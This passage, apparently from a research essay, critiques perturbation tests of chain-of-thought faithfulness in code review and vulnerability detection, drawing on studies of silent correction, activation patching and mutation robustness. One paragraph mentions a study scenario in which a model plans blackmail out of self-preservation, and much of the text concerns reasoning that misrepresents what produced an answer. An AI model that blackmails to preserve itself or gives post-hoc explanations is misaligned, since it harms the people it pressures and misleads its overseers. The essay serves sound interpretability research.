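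*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) counts silent correction as evidence of unfaithfulness, because anyone who followed the written steps literally would not reach the model's answer. That judgment is fair for the run in which the correction happens. It applies to the unedited run only if the model overrides its own reasoning as readily as it overrides a planted mistake, and Phan's results suggest it doesn't. Without planted mistakes, wrong reasoning was followed by a right answer on at most 1.9% of questions.

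That figure exaggerates the contrast because it counts all questions, including the many where the reasoning was right. Of all GSM8K questions, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned wrongly on 17.5% and recovered on 1.9%. It therefore recovered from about one in nine of its wrong chains, which is still far below the rate for planted mistakes. Difficulty probably explains part of the remaining gap, since a model tends to make its own mistakes on problems it can't easily solve another way.

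### Other copies of the same reason

A verdict can survive because the tester damaged one statement of a reason and left another intact. The addition chains contain the number 511 twice, first as the result of one sum and then as the start of the next. The next sum changed to match in 9.4% of cases when Kang and colleagues changed only the first copy, in 21.1% when they changed only the second, and in every case when they changed both. Similarly, the final answer never changed when they altered only the last statement of the sum, but it changed in 99.2% of cases when they altered both statements.

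Kang's group suggests that when the copies disagree, the model usually works out what the number should be from the original problem. The copies agree in an ordinary chain, so editing both is closer to normal conditions than editing just one, and it gives the opposite impression of whether the model uses the number. In an explanation of `largest`, `best = 0` might appear in both the description of the first line and the conclusion. Changing only one mention would create the same kind of conflict.

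Deleting a reason isn't reliable either, because the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues found this in their blackmail scenario, so after removing a sentence they kept resampling the continuation until the idea no longer appeared anywhere later. When they measured effects without this precaution, different kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. With the idea fully absent, sentences that formed the plan stood out as more important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. If a tester deletes the sentence about `best = 0` and the model restates it two lines later, an unchanged verdict doesn't show whether the model needed the sentence.

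### Shifts that leave the verdict in place

An edit can have the same effect on two verdicts and flip only one of them. This effect can be measured in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of "incorrect" and the verdict flips at 0. If an edit to the explanation lowers the log-odds by 4, a *p* of 95% falls to about 26% and the verdict changes, but a *p* of 99% falls only to about 64% and the verdict stays the same. Models tend to be most confident about easy programs, so a test that records only the verdict is especially likely to miss the explanation's influence there.

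Kang and colleagues found this kind of mixture in the addition chains. After an edit, the original number and the altered one often both had substantial probability. The researchers took this to mean that the processes leading to each number were active at once, and that a step is usually part computation and part justification. The 39.3% average reflects only which number had the highest probability.

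### How an edit can move the model off a step

The tests so far don't show whether the model was ignoring a step all along or stopped using it because of the edit. Kang and colleagues tried to find out by intervening inside the model at the step "511 + 30 =", where changing the text had produced the matching sum in only 21.1% of cases.

They first used activation patching, which means copying internal values from one run of a model into another to see their effect. They took the internal values for an altered number and inserted them into one of the model's successive processing layers at a time. When they did this in layers 5 to 19, the model mostly produced the altered sum. In earlier or later layers, it mostly produced the original. The late failures are unsurprising if the model has already chosen the next number by then. The early failures suggest that the first few layers compare the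 number with the rest of the chain, and that a number inserted after those layers is not checked.

To find where the check happens, the researchers also inserted the altered values at every layer up to a chosen point, and got much the same pattern. If the model had detected the error while processing later text, using values from the number's early layers, altering all of those layers should have kept the rate of altered sums low throughout. The researchers concluded that a sign of the error probably appears in the number's own internal values around layer 4 or 5, and that inserting new values after that point overwrites it.

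The next experiment tested attention, the mechanism that determines how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text. The researchers recorded attention patterns from 20 other, unedited addition problems and forced the model to use them on the 256 edited chains. The model then produced the altered sum in 73.3% of cases, coincidentally the same as the share of open corrections. Freezing attention might have caused this increase by itself, so the researchers repeated the procedure with patterns from edited versions of the same 20 problems. This time the model produced the altered sum in only 14.7% of cases.

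The attention pattern from ordinary runs carries the written number into the next sum, but the pattern from edited runs mostly doesn't. The simplest explanation is that the model normally attends to the number at this step and attends elsewhere when the number seems wrong. A tester who only changed the text would have seen the 21.1% and concluded that the model hardly used the step.

The effect was clearest at this step. At the step that copies the finished sum, imposing ordinary attention made the altered answer less common, which the researchers attribute to damage from the procedure. Forcing attention is also an intervention, so the 73.3% figure doesn't directly measure what happens in an ordinary run. The evidence also comes from only one model doing sums. In code, a planted claim that `best` starts at the first element conflicts with a line the model can see, so a similar shift seems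 plausible, but these experiments don't establish it.

### Easy tasks and "decorative" steps

Some researchers draw a much stronger conclusion from unchanged answers, that the reasoning is decorative. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses the term for a reasoning step that has minimal causal effect on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* applies it to whole tasks, based on three measurements. When DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled reviews as positive or negative, removing one sentence of its reasoning changed the answer in 10.8% of cases, and showing it a single sentence of its reasoning was enough to recover the answer in 96.7%. The model was also about one percentage point less accurate with reasoning than without it.

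The last measurement is the strongest evidence. If a model does as well without reasoning, the need to get the right answer does little to make it describe its own process truthfully. A developer could reasonably drop the reasoning to save computing time. But a model can use steps it doesn't need, just as someone who knows a route may still follow the signs.

Lanham's group counted how often a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, and treated matching answers as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated this with three other families of models in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*. Weak models often chose the same answer letter regardless of the options, so the researchers divided each score by how often the model kept its letter when they shuffled the options.

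After this correction, measured unfaithfulness had a strong positive correlation with accuracy (*R*² = 0.74, compared with 0.025 before). They argued that higher accuracy doesn't necessarily make a model's reasoning less faithful, and warned against using the rate of changed answers to assess faithfulness. The models are old, but part of the correlation follows from arithmetic that applies to any model. A model that is right with probability *a* without reasoning and *b* with it must be right both times, and so give the same answer, with probability at least *a* + *b* − 1.

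By the same arithmetic, an easy task could account for nearly all of the DeepSeek result, even if the model had used every step of its reasoning. Each test prompt in the sentiment study contained the full review again, so the model could simply relabel it. A model could have relied on its reasoning the first time, then ignored the supplied steps in every test and judged the review afresh. The study's figures put DeepSeek's accuracy at about 95% with reasoning and about 96% without it, and two sets of answers this accurate must agree on between 91% and 99% of reviews. Such a model would therefore give its original answer in 91% to 99% of cases when supplied with a single sentence of the reasoning, and change its answer in 1% to 9% of cases after a removal. The measured figures were 96.7%, which is within the first range, and 10.8%, which is slightly above the second.

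One of the study's experiments also suggests that the task matters. Removing a step changed DeepSeek's answer in 8% of cases on artificial reviews with one obvious keyword, and in 28% on reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* concludes that conflicting signals elicit genuine reasoning. But such signals also make a review harder to label at a glance, which would produce the same increase.

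The best counterargument is that another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, behaved very differently on the same easy reviews, but its results look like a scoring error. Removing a step changed its answer in 88.3% of cases, and a single step recovered the answer in only 1.6%. Random guessing between the two labels would have recovered it about half the time. The 1.6% rate probably means that most responses contained no readable answer and the scoring counted them as changes. A similar error occurred elsewhere in the study, where correcting the program that read the answers reduced the rate of changed answers for Claude Opus on news topics from 73% to 3.5%.

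The study also tries to rule out redundancy, but it reverses an inequality. It argues that if a model has *k* sufficient lines of reasoning, removing a step should change the answer in at most 1/*k* of cases. GPT-5.4's answers changed in only 0.1% of cases, from which the study infers at least 1,000 lines of reasoning, an absurd number for judging a review. The inequality gives *at most* 1,000, and just two fully sufficient lines would bring the rate to zero, as with the two faults in `largest`.

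### When an unchanged verdict does count against an explanation

An unchanged verdict is good evidence only if the tester can rule out the other ways of keeping it. For an edit to a chain of thought about code, four conditions matter most:

- The model can't reliably judge this program without written reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) pairs its edits with a comparison of accuracy with and without reasoning. Accuracy over a whole set of programs can hide easy cases, so the tester should also run the program in question several times without reasoning.
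- The cited fault is the only ground for the verdict, and the edit changes every mention of it.
- The model neither corrects the edit nor restores the original reason when it continues. Silent correction leaves no trace in the text, so this condition is the hardest to check.
- The probability of the verdict stays about the same, as well as the verdict itself.

Suppose a long function has a single fault, and a model almost never finds it without writing out its reasoning. With reasoning, it answers "incorrect" and cites the fault. The tester then replaces every mention of the fault in the reasoning with a plausible statement that the line is fine. The model accepts the edited reasoning without objection and still answers "incorrect" with the same confidence. It would be hard to argue that the model gave this answer because of the cited fault. It is especially important here that the model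 rarely finds the fault without written reasoning, because otherwise it might have spotted the fault before writing anything and then reported it accurately.

When the explanation is written after the verdict, the tester has to edit the program instead. Suppose the tester repairs the only fault, and the model still answers "incorrect" and cites the same line. The new explanation is unsound, and the verdict evidently doesn't depend on what the line now says. If the model gives the same response to many repaired programs, its explanations are a poor guide to what drives its verdicts. A single case could be a misreading of the repaired line that the explanation reports faithfully.

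## Why a verdict can change when the program's behaviour does not

Suppose a tester renames `best` to `v1` in `largest`, and the model's verdict switches from "incorrect" to "correct". The function still starts at 0 and fails on lists of negative numbers, so the reason in the original explanation still holds. The model may have relied on that reason even though its verdict changed. It may have been unsure, or the old name may have given it useful information. The edit may also have made the program harder to follow, or changed its behaviour in a way the tester didn't notice.

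A verdict is unstable if it changes when the program's behaviour doesn't. Showing that an explanation is unsound requires checking it against the program, and showing that it is unfaithful requires finding out what produced the verdict. Studies of code have found many unstable verdicts and unsound explanations, but have collected little evidence about what produced the verdicts.

### Verdicts near the threshold

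Suppose a model answers "correct" for a particular program with probability *p* on each independent run. Two runs disagree if the first answer is "correct" and the second "incorrect", or the reverse. Each case has probability *p*(1 − *p*), so the runs disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 18% at *p* = 0.9 and 48% at *p* = 0.6. These disagreements occur even when the program is not edited, so a tester has to subtract this baseline rate before attributing flips to an edit.

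The baseline depends on the probability of a "correct" verdict on each program, not on the average across programs. If a model answers "correct" with probability 0.9 on every program, two independent runs on the same program will give different verdicts 18% of the time. A model that always answers "correct" on nine programs out of ten and always "incorrect" on the tenth has the same share of "correct" verdicts, but its verdicts never change between runs.

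If an edit moves the probability of a given verdict from *p* to *q*, the verdicts before and after disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). For a move from 0.6 to 0.4 that is 52%, four points above the 48% expected if the probability had stayed at 0.6. So when a model is uncertain, many verdicts may flip even if the edit has little effect, and a real shift of 20 points barely raises the number of flips.

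Testers often remove the randomness by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose the most probable next word. Repeated runs then mostly agree, but the verdict is no more certain than before. If the model answers directly, an edit that lowers the probability of "correct" from 51% to 49% will flip the verdict every time. If it writes a chain of thought first, a small edit can change one early word and, as a result, the rest of the reasoning.

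Both explanations can be faithful when the verdict changes but the program's behaviour does not. In one run the model might try `[-3, -1]`, get 0 and answer "incorrect". In another it might try `[3, 7, 5]`, get 7 and answer "correct". Each explanation reports the check that led to its verdict, although the second check missed the bug.

A good model should also change its verdict fairly easily when it is close to the threshold. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 60% of the programs to which it gives a 60% chance of being correct are correct. Suppose such a model gives a program a 60% chance, or odds of 3 to 2, and a variable name had doubled those odds. If the tester removes the name, the odds fall to 3 to 4, or 43%, and the verdict changes. Had the model started at 95%, it would have fallen only to about 90% and kept its verdict. An overconfident model that gave the same program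 a 99% chance would also keep its verdict, so a test that rewards invariance can favour overconfidence over good calibration.

### When a name is legitimate evidence

Whether a name should count as evidence depends on what the tester asks. If the tester asks what `largest([3, 7, 5])` returns, the loop variable's name is irrelevant, because the code determines the answer. If the tester asks whether the program is correct, the answer depends on what somebody wanted it to do, and names are often the best available clue to that.

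Suppose the function in the running example were called `largest_price` and its argument `prices`. Prices are not normally negative, so a reviewer could reasonably accept `best = 0`. If the tester renames the function to `f` and the argument to `xs`, the reviewer loses that justification and should be less sure. A model that changes its verdict from "correct" to "incorrect" after the renaming has responded sensibly, and its original explanation, that prices can't be negative, may have been faithful.

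A security verdict can depend on a function's name. If a program passes user input through a function called `escape_html`, and the prompt doesn't include the body of that function, the name is the only evidence that the input is safe. Renaming the function to `g7` doesn't change the program's behaviour, but it removes a reason to judge the program safe. Testers can avoid most of these cases by giving the model a full specification and the code of every relevant function.

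### What else an edit can change

Some edits make a program harder to trace. Here is `largest` after two of them, which turn the `for` loop into a `while` loop and move the last pass through the loop to a separate block:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    i = 0
    while i < len(xs) - 1:
        x = xs[i]
        if x > best:
            best = x
        i += 1
    if len(xs) > i:
        x = xs[i]
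        if x > best:
            best = x
        i += 1
    return best
```

This version always returns the same result as the original, but it has 14 lines instead of 6 and an extra variable to follow. If a model works through a program step by step and gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake in about 82% of runs, and 40 steps in about 67%. A model that relies entirely on its written reasoning would change its answer more often after this edit because it makes more mistakes in that reasoning.

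An edit can also make the code look unlike the model's training data. Few programmers call a variable `uoWIfiQc`, and a model may read such code less reliably while still using the same method. The original program, by contrast, may be so well known that the model recalls its output and then composes a trace to match, which would make the explanation unfaithful. Renaming the variables might expose this by disrupting recall, but the resulting change of verdict would look the same as one caused by a tracing mistake in unfamiliar code.

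Finally, the edit may not preserve the program's behaviour. Researchers often check this by running tests, which cover only some inputs. If every test list for `largest` contains a positive number, replacing `best = 0` with `best = xs[0]` changes no test result, so the edit counts as meaning-preserving even though it repairs the fault. A model that switched from "incorrect" to "correct" would be right, but the tester would record it as unstable. Untested inputs matter a great deal for verdicts about correctness or security, which concern every possible input, but not when the model only has to predict the output for a tested input.

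### A fall from 97% to 29%

The most striking reported result for code comes from Pedro Orvalho and Marta Kwiatkowska's *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025, since revised). They asked models to predict a program's output and explain the prediction. They made five kinds of edit to the programs: renaming variables, reversing comparisons (`x > best` becomes `best < x`), swapping the branches of `if` statements, turning `for` loops into `while` loops, and unrolling loops, which means moving the last one or two passes outside the loop, as in the example above. They counted an edited program as equivalent if it passed all its tests.

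The first version covered six models with at most 8 billion parameters. The revision covers nine, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3. On the original programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of 479 contest problems, GPT-5.2 predicted 97.1% of the outputs correctly and Gemini-3 predicted all of them. After loop unrolling, their scores fell to 29.0% and 29.6%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the best commercial models are fragile.

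The two models' revised scores are suspiciously close. The scores give the share of distinct programs solved, so on a benchmark of 479 programs, Gemini-3's 29.6% is 142 programs and GPT-5.2's 29.0% is 139. If only 142 programs contained a loop that the researchers could unroll, and the rest stayed in the denominator, Gemini-3 would have solved every unrolled program and GPT-5.2 about 98% of them, the same rates as before the edit.

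Details from the first version support this reading. The unrolling procedure works on `while` loops, and each edited program contained at most one mutation, so a program with only `for` loops may have had no unrolled version. When models could try the edited versions as well as the original, unrolling added the fewest extra solved programs for all six models on both benchmarks, as one would expect if it applied to the fewest programs. Qwen2.5-Coder, with only 7 billion parameters, scored 60% on unrolled LiveCodeBench programs in that version, compared with 62% on the originals. GPT-5.2 is very unlikely to do half as well, so its fall to 29% is probably an artefact of counting. To rule out such an artefact, the researchers would have to compare each unrolled program with its own original and leave out the programs that they couldn't unroll.

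The count may also be biased in the opposite direction, making the edited programs look easier than they are. The researchers made up to two edited variants of a program for each mutation. If solving either one is enough, a model with an independent 60% chance of solving each gets credit 84% of the time when there are two variants.

Extra chances also affect the first version's main evidence of instability. There, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska counted a program as solved if the model got the original or any edited variant right. Qwen2.5-Coder's score rose from 62.0% to 93.1%, which they took as a sign that it relies on syntax. But a program could have ten variants, and after each wrong answer the model was told so and could try again, up to five times. Some of the rise would probably have occurred even if the model had been given the original program eleven times.

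SemCoder, another small model, is a better test because it ran at temperature 0 with only one attempt at each variant. Its score still rose from 48.0% to 84.6%. With renaming alone it reached 71.6%, although its accuracy on the renamed programs was 49%, almost the same as on the originals. Renaming must therefore have led it to solve many programs it had failed before and fail many it had solved, a real instability that the average accuracy does not show.

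Experts also labeled the reasoning behind correct predictions. They found flaws in 61% of cases for Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model with 3 billion parameters, and in 13% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's correct predictions had sound reasoning. But some of the labels look generous. In one example labeled sound, Llama 3.2 has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 8. It lists six numbers (1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8) but gives the total as seven. In another, GraniteCode answers `True`, is told that this is wrong, and then answers `False` with a sound explanation. By then only one answer was left, so the model could have written the explanation to fit it.

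These labels show that some correct predictions come with unsound explanations. They cover only the unedited programs, so they can't show whether the reasoning changed along with the predictions. The study also didn't test whether the written reasoning produced the predictions, so it doesn't establish that the explanations are unfaithful.

### Retesting only the successes

Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, report a similarly large effect on a different task. They put a fault into one line of a Python or Java program and asked ten models for the number of the faulty line. When a model got it right, they edited the rest of the program without changing its behaviour and asked again. In 78% of cases, the model no longer found the fault.

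Some of these failures would have occurred without any edits, because the researchers retested each model only on programs where it had already found the fault. If a model has a 30% chance of finding the fault in any program on each attempt, it will miss 70% of the faults it found the first time. If it always finds certain faults and never finds the others, it will miss none of them. The study doesn't report how often the models fail when they are rerun on unedited programs. That rate could be anywhere from zero to very high, since the models usually found between 10% and 45% of the Python faults of each type.

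Repeating an edit gives more convincing evidence of an effect. In Python, average accuracy on the retested programs fell from 42.9% after one application of an edit to 29.3% after eight. Ordinary disagreement between runs should be about the same at both levels, so the edits probably caused most of this 13.5-point fall, though the effect is still far smaller than the headline figure suggests.

Some of the edits were also misleading. The researchers replaced comments with false descriptions and gave variables misleading names, such as `index` for a count. A model that relies on comments will go wrong, but so might a programmer. These edits are closer to the cues in the `# passes all tests` example than to a plain renaming. Inserting code that never runs reduced accuracy even further, to 20.4%, compared with 25.6% for misleading comments and 29.0% for misleading variable names.

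One of the study's examples may involve a second fault. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a planted error in a program that places queens on a chessboard. After the researchers changed some names and added a misleading comment, the model pointed instead to the line `result.append(list())`. They count this as a mistake, but as printed, that line records an empty list for each solution instead of the arrangement of queens, which would also make the output wrong. If the full program contains the line in this form, the model moved from one real fault to another.

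Haroon and colleagues scored only line numbers, so their results show instability. A model could have given a faithful explanation both before and after the perturbation, or neither time.

### Right verdicts with the wrong cause

Explanations can be wrong even when the verdict is right and nobody has edited the program. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 114 known vulnerabilities from real software, using the code before and after the official patch. The models had to say whether the code was vulnerable and name the cause. GPT-5 compared the stated cause with a reference that human experts had checked. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong cause.

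The researchers illustrate the problem with a C function that reads past the end of a block of memory because of a call to `strncpy`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified the function as vulnerable, but its explanation would lead a programmer who followed it to repair the wrong line, because it attributed the flaw to a later call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice.

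The models were right in only 52.5% of their 4,560 answers. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time, since half the samples were vulnerable. Many of the correct verdicts must have been lucky, so it's not surprising that correct verdicts often came with a wrong cause. The share also fell from 34.6% to 26.1% when the prompt named the type of vulnerability to look for.

The 30.3% figure could be too low or too high. The correct verdicts include "safe" verdicts on patched code, for which the scoring didn't require a matching cause, so the share among correct "vulnerable" verdicts is probably higher. But a model that named a genuine weakness other than the one in the reference would be counted as wrong, which would make the figure too high. Errors by GPT-5 matter less. Experts who checked 400 of its judgments disagreed with 9% of its mismatches and 1.5% of its matches, and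 correcting for this would lower the figure only to about 29%.

This is evidence of unsoundness. Claude may well have called the C function vulnerable *because* it misjudged `sprintf`, in which case the explanation was a faithful account of a mistake. Lu and colleagues often found errors such as ignoring evidence against a conclusion and misreading the logic within a function. Models that reason badly would make such errors, and so would models that invent a justification after reaching a verdict.

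The researchers then tested whether the reasoning survived edits. They took 100 small programs, covering five types of vulnerability, from Juliet, a public suite of test programs with known flaws. They first removed comments, function names and anything else that gave the answer away. Next they applied 26 kinds of meaning-preserving edit, such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs, while leaving the lines responsible for the flaw untouched. Every edited program had to compile, and two of the researchers independently checked that its meaning had not changed, which is much stricter than running a few tests. Five programs failed and had to be revised.

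Each model's score was a version of F1, which combines recall (the share of vulnerable programs that the model catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are right). A vulnerable program counted as caught only if the model also named the right cause. After the edits, the average score fell from 53.5 to 26.8 with a basic prompt, and from 62.0 to 47.5 when the prompt named the type of vulnerability. The reported recall figures fit 50 vulnerable programs before the edits and 52 afterwards, but a difference of two programs can't explain falls this large.

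The score combines the verdict with the cause, so it doesn't show whether a model kept its verdict but named a different cause, or missed the flaw altogether. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that the edits mainly made flaws harder to find. On the edited programs, the model scored 22.9 with the basic prompt but 80.0 when it knew what type of flaw to look for, although knowing the type also makes the cause easier to guess.

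Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that improved after the edits, with its score rising from 51.5 to 57.8 when the prompt named the type of vulnerability. The researchers found that its answers explicitly recognized the inserted changes, which they suggest could be a result of training against such edits. But its recall rose from 52% to 79% while its precision fell from 51% to 46%, so it also raised more false alarms. One possible reason is that deliberately disguised code looks suspicious. If so, the model was treating the edits as evidence, and its higher score isn't a sign of invariance. With the basic prompt, its score fell from 40.0 to 24.1, as the other models' scores did.

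### Detectors trained to explain themselves

In *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined whether training a model to reason makes its security verdicts more stable. They trained five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters to detect vulnerabilities, once with verdicts alone and once with written reasoning before each verdict. They made seven kinds of edit to the test programs, including random function names and extra comments and line breaks, and ran the models at temperature 0.

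The models' F1 scores fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points without written reasoning. With it, most fell by no more than 1.1 points, and some rose slightly. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes the models significantly more robust.

The conclusion is less secure for one of the two test sets, which pairs each vulnerable function with its patched version. The models trained to reason were right only 52% to 54% of the time on these pairs. Their F1 scores were about one to three points above what they would have got by labelling functions "vulnerable" at random at the same rate. A score this close to guessing can't fall much, even if an edit changes half of the verdicts. The other test set pairs vulnerable functions with unrelated safe ones. The same models reached 62% to 68% accuracy there, so the small falls in score are stronger evidence, although flips in opposite directions could still cancel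 out, as they did for SemCoder.

The reasoning also made the models miss more vulnerabilities. One DeepSeek model caught 73% of the vulnerable functions in the paired set without reasoning and 46% with it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model defaults to calling code safe when it can't construct a complete argument for a vulnerability. If so, the written reasoning affects the verdict, but they didn't test this by editing the reasoning.

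How the training examples were produced also matters for faithfulness. GPT-5.4 received the code, the right answer, the type of vulnerability and the developer's description of the change, and had to write step-by-step reasoning that led to the answer. The models therefore learned from explanations that another model had written to fit a known verdict. Their own explanations could still be faithful, since they write the reasoning before the verdict and may use it. But the training rewarded them for writing as if they had worked out the answer, whether or not they had.

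The study shows instability in the models that gave only verdicts, without explanations to assess. It also examined wrong verdicts from the models trained to reason and found that their reasoning often contained errors about the order in which code runs or made-up facts about library functions. Those explanations are unsound, but the study does not establish whether they were faithful.

### Asking for an explanation

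A verdict can also change when the program stays the same and the tester only adds a request for an explanation. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a task description and a program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. One prompt asked only for "yes" or "no", another asked for the verdict followed by a brief explanation, and a third also asked for a corrected program if the verdict was "no".

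| Share of correct HumanEval programs rejected | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

The explanation came after the verdict, so its text can't have caused these changes. But the request for it was already in the prompt and could act as a cue. The longest prompt asked for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was "no", which may have suggested that the program had a fault. GPT-4o's rate of accepting faulty programs also fell, from 2.4% to zero, so it seems to have become stricter about all programs rather than better at telling good ones from bad. Mistral became more lenient when asked for an explanation alone, rejecting fewer correct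 programs and accepting more faulty ones (14.6%, up from 6.7%).

Random variation between runs could explain some of the smaller differences. In a later experiment, Jin and Chen report a second set of results for the longest prompt. GPT-4o's rejection rate was 70.7%, close to the earlier 73.2%, but Claude's was 46.0% instead of 36.0%, and Gemini's was 25.0% instead of 34.1%. With the second set, Gemini's apparent increase disappears. GPT-4o's increase is much too large for such variation to explain.

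The rejected programs were correct, so any explanation that defended the rejection was unsound. The researchers sorted 4,190 of these explanations and found that 48% claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would fail. Another 14% invented a requirement that wasn't in the task description. The researchers acknowledge that some of these may reflect real ambiguity about what the program was supposed to do.

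They also checked explanations of faulty programs that the models had rightly rejected. GPT-4o's explanations matched the known symptom in 98% of HumanEval cases but the known type of fault in only 59%. The labels are rather coarse. In one example, a function for counting digits contains the loop condition `while n != 12`. The model's explanation is correct that this condition stops the loop too early, but it describes the problem as missing logic. The fault is labelled as a wrong value in the reference, so the explanation counts as a mismatch even though it would lead a programmer to the right line.

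Some explanations contradicted the verdicts they followed. GPT-4o produced 61 of these contradictions, in about 2% of its explained verdicts, and in 93% of them it rejected the program and then described it as correct. Gemini produced 147, mostly by accepting a program and then listing faults in it. An explanation that supports the opposite verdict can't accurately describe why the model gave the verdict it did. These contradictions are closer to evidence of unfaithfulness than any of the verdict changes, although the model may have reached a different conclusion while writing the explanation, after it had already given its verdict.

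## How much evidence a perturbation score carries

Suppose a tester edits the reasoning behind a verdict and the verdict survives. That counts against the explanation only if verdicts survive more often when the explanation is post-hoc than when the model used it. The likelihood ratio expresses how much more often. It is the probability of the result if the explanation was post-hoc, divided by the probability of the same result if the model used it. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it:

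```
odds after = odds before × P(unchanged | post-hoc) / P(unchanged | used)
```

Suppose 30% of a hypothetical model's explanations are post-hoc, and the verdict survives an edit in 95% of those cases. If verdicts also survive in 70% of the cases where the model used its explanation, the likelihood ratio is 95/70, or about 1.4. Out of 1,000 explanations, 285 that were post-hoc and 490 that the model used would keep their verdicts, so an unchanged verdict raises the probability that an explanation was post-hoc only from 30% to about 37%. If verdicts survive in just 10% of the cases where the model used its explanation, the ratio is 9.5 and the probability rises to about 80%.

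A changed verdict can be more informative than an unchanged one. In the first version of the example, the verdict would change for 15 post-hoc explanations and 210 used ones, so a change lowers the probability of post-hoc reasoning from 30% to about 7%. An unchanged verdict is weak evidence that an explanation is post-hoc, but a changed verdict is fairly good evidence that it was used, as long as models rarely change their verdicts by chance or because they defer to the planted text.

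Most studies report only how often verdicts survived overall, which combines the two rates. In the first version that figure is 77.5%, close to the 77% that Khanzadeh took as proof that an agent's reasoning was theatre. The figure would also be 77.5% if three quarters of the explanations were post-hoc and verdicts survived in 95% of those cases and 25% of the others. Then 92% of the surviving verdicts would have post-hoc explanations, compared with 37% in the first version.

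Repeating a weak test helps if the results are independent. Eight unchanged verdicts, each with a ratio of 1.4, would then raise the probability from 30% to over 80%. But a model that can work out the verdict again after one edit can usually do so after the next, so results from edits to the same explanation are rarely independent. And if used and post-hoc explanations respond identically, as in the theorem from *SIFT*, the ratio is 1 and repeating the test doesn't change the probability.

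To measure the two rates, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. Some have used human labels, and others have used models whose knowledge they edited.

### Detectors compared with human labels

Shen and colleagues compared eleven detectors of unfaithful reasoning on FaithCoT-Bench, their set of labelled chains of thought. Five are perturbation tests, which insert mistakes, remove steps, cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it, or shuffle the answer options. Two track the model's probabilities, two ask another language model to judge the text, and two are simple baselines. The researchers tested the detectors on four question sets and four models, but the probability-based ones worked only with the two open models.

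One of the two judges had the highest F1 score in 15 of the 16 combinations of question set and model. The perturbation tests often had F1 scores between 40% and 60%, but a detector that called every chain unfaithful would score about 50% overall, because the annotators labelled about a third of the chains (389 of 1,183) unfaithful.

The researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is harder to inflate. It is 0 when a detector agrees with the annotators no more than expected by chance, and 1 when agreement is perfect. Averaged over the 16 combinations, kappa was about 0.20 for inserting mistakes and 0.09 for removing steps. For removing steps, it was below zero in half of the combinations. Answer tracing, a probability-based detector that checks whether confidence in the answer grows as the reasoning proceeds, had a kappa below zero in seven of eight cases. The judge that assessed whole chains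 scored between 0.30 and 0.67 on the logic and mathematics questions.

### A score that ranks explanations backwards

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined a step-removal score that comes with the benchmark. For a chain with *T* steps and final answer *a*, the score is the average change in the probability of *a* when one step is missing:

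```
score = (1/T) × Σ |P(a | whole chain) − P(a | chain without step i)|
```

The score is the average change in the answer's probability when each step is removed in turn. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 with all three steps of a chain, 0.8 without the first, 0.5 without the second and 0.9 without the third, the score is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0)/3, or about 0.17. A high score means that the answer depends on many of the stated steps, which is supposed to indicate faithfulness.

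The researchers compared detectors by AUROC, which here is the chance that a detector rates a random unfaithful chain as less faithful than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a detector scores below 0.5 if it tends to rate unfaithful chains as more faithful. For a yes-or-no test, AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two survival rates, so the two invented tests above would get 0.625 and 0.925.

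The step-removal score got 0.349. The table gives results for 633 chains from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, of which 363 ended in a correct answer and 270 in an incorrect one.

| Signal of unfaithfulness | All chains | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Large number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Incorrect answer | 0.696 | – | – |
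| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

The score clearly ranked faithful reasoning as less faithful than post-hoc reasoning on correct answers, and was indistinguishable from guessing on incorrect ones. Reversing the score would give an overall AUROC of 0.651, about as informative as the weaker of the invented tests. The judge received the question, the options and the model's full response, but not the right answer. The judge's AUROC was 0.782 on the full set of 1,303 labelled chains, which included those from two closed models.

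Treating every chain with an incorrect answer as unfaithful gave 0.696. This rule requires an answer key, so it isn't a usable detector. In the full set, 69% of unfaithful chains and 29% of faithful ones ended in an incorrect answer, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. An incorrect answer would therefore raise the probability that its chain was unfaithful from 26% to 45%.

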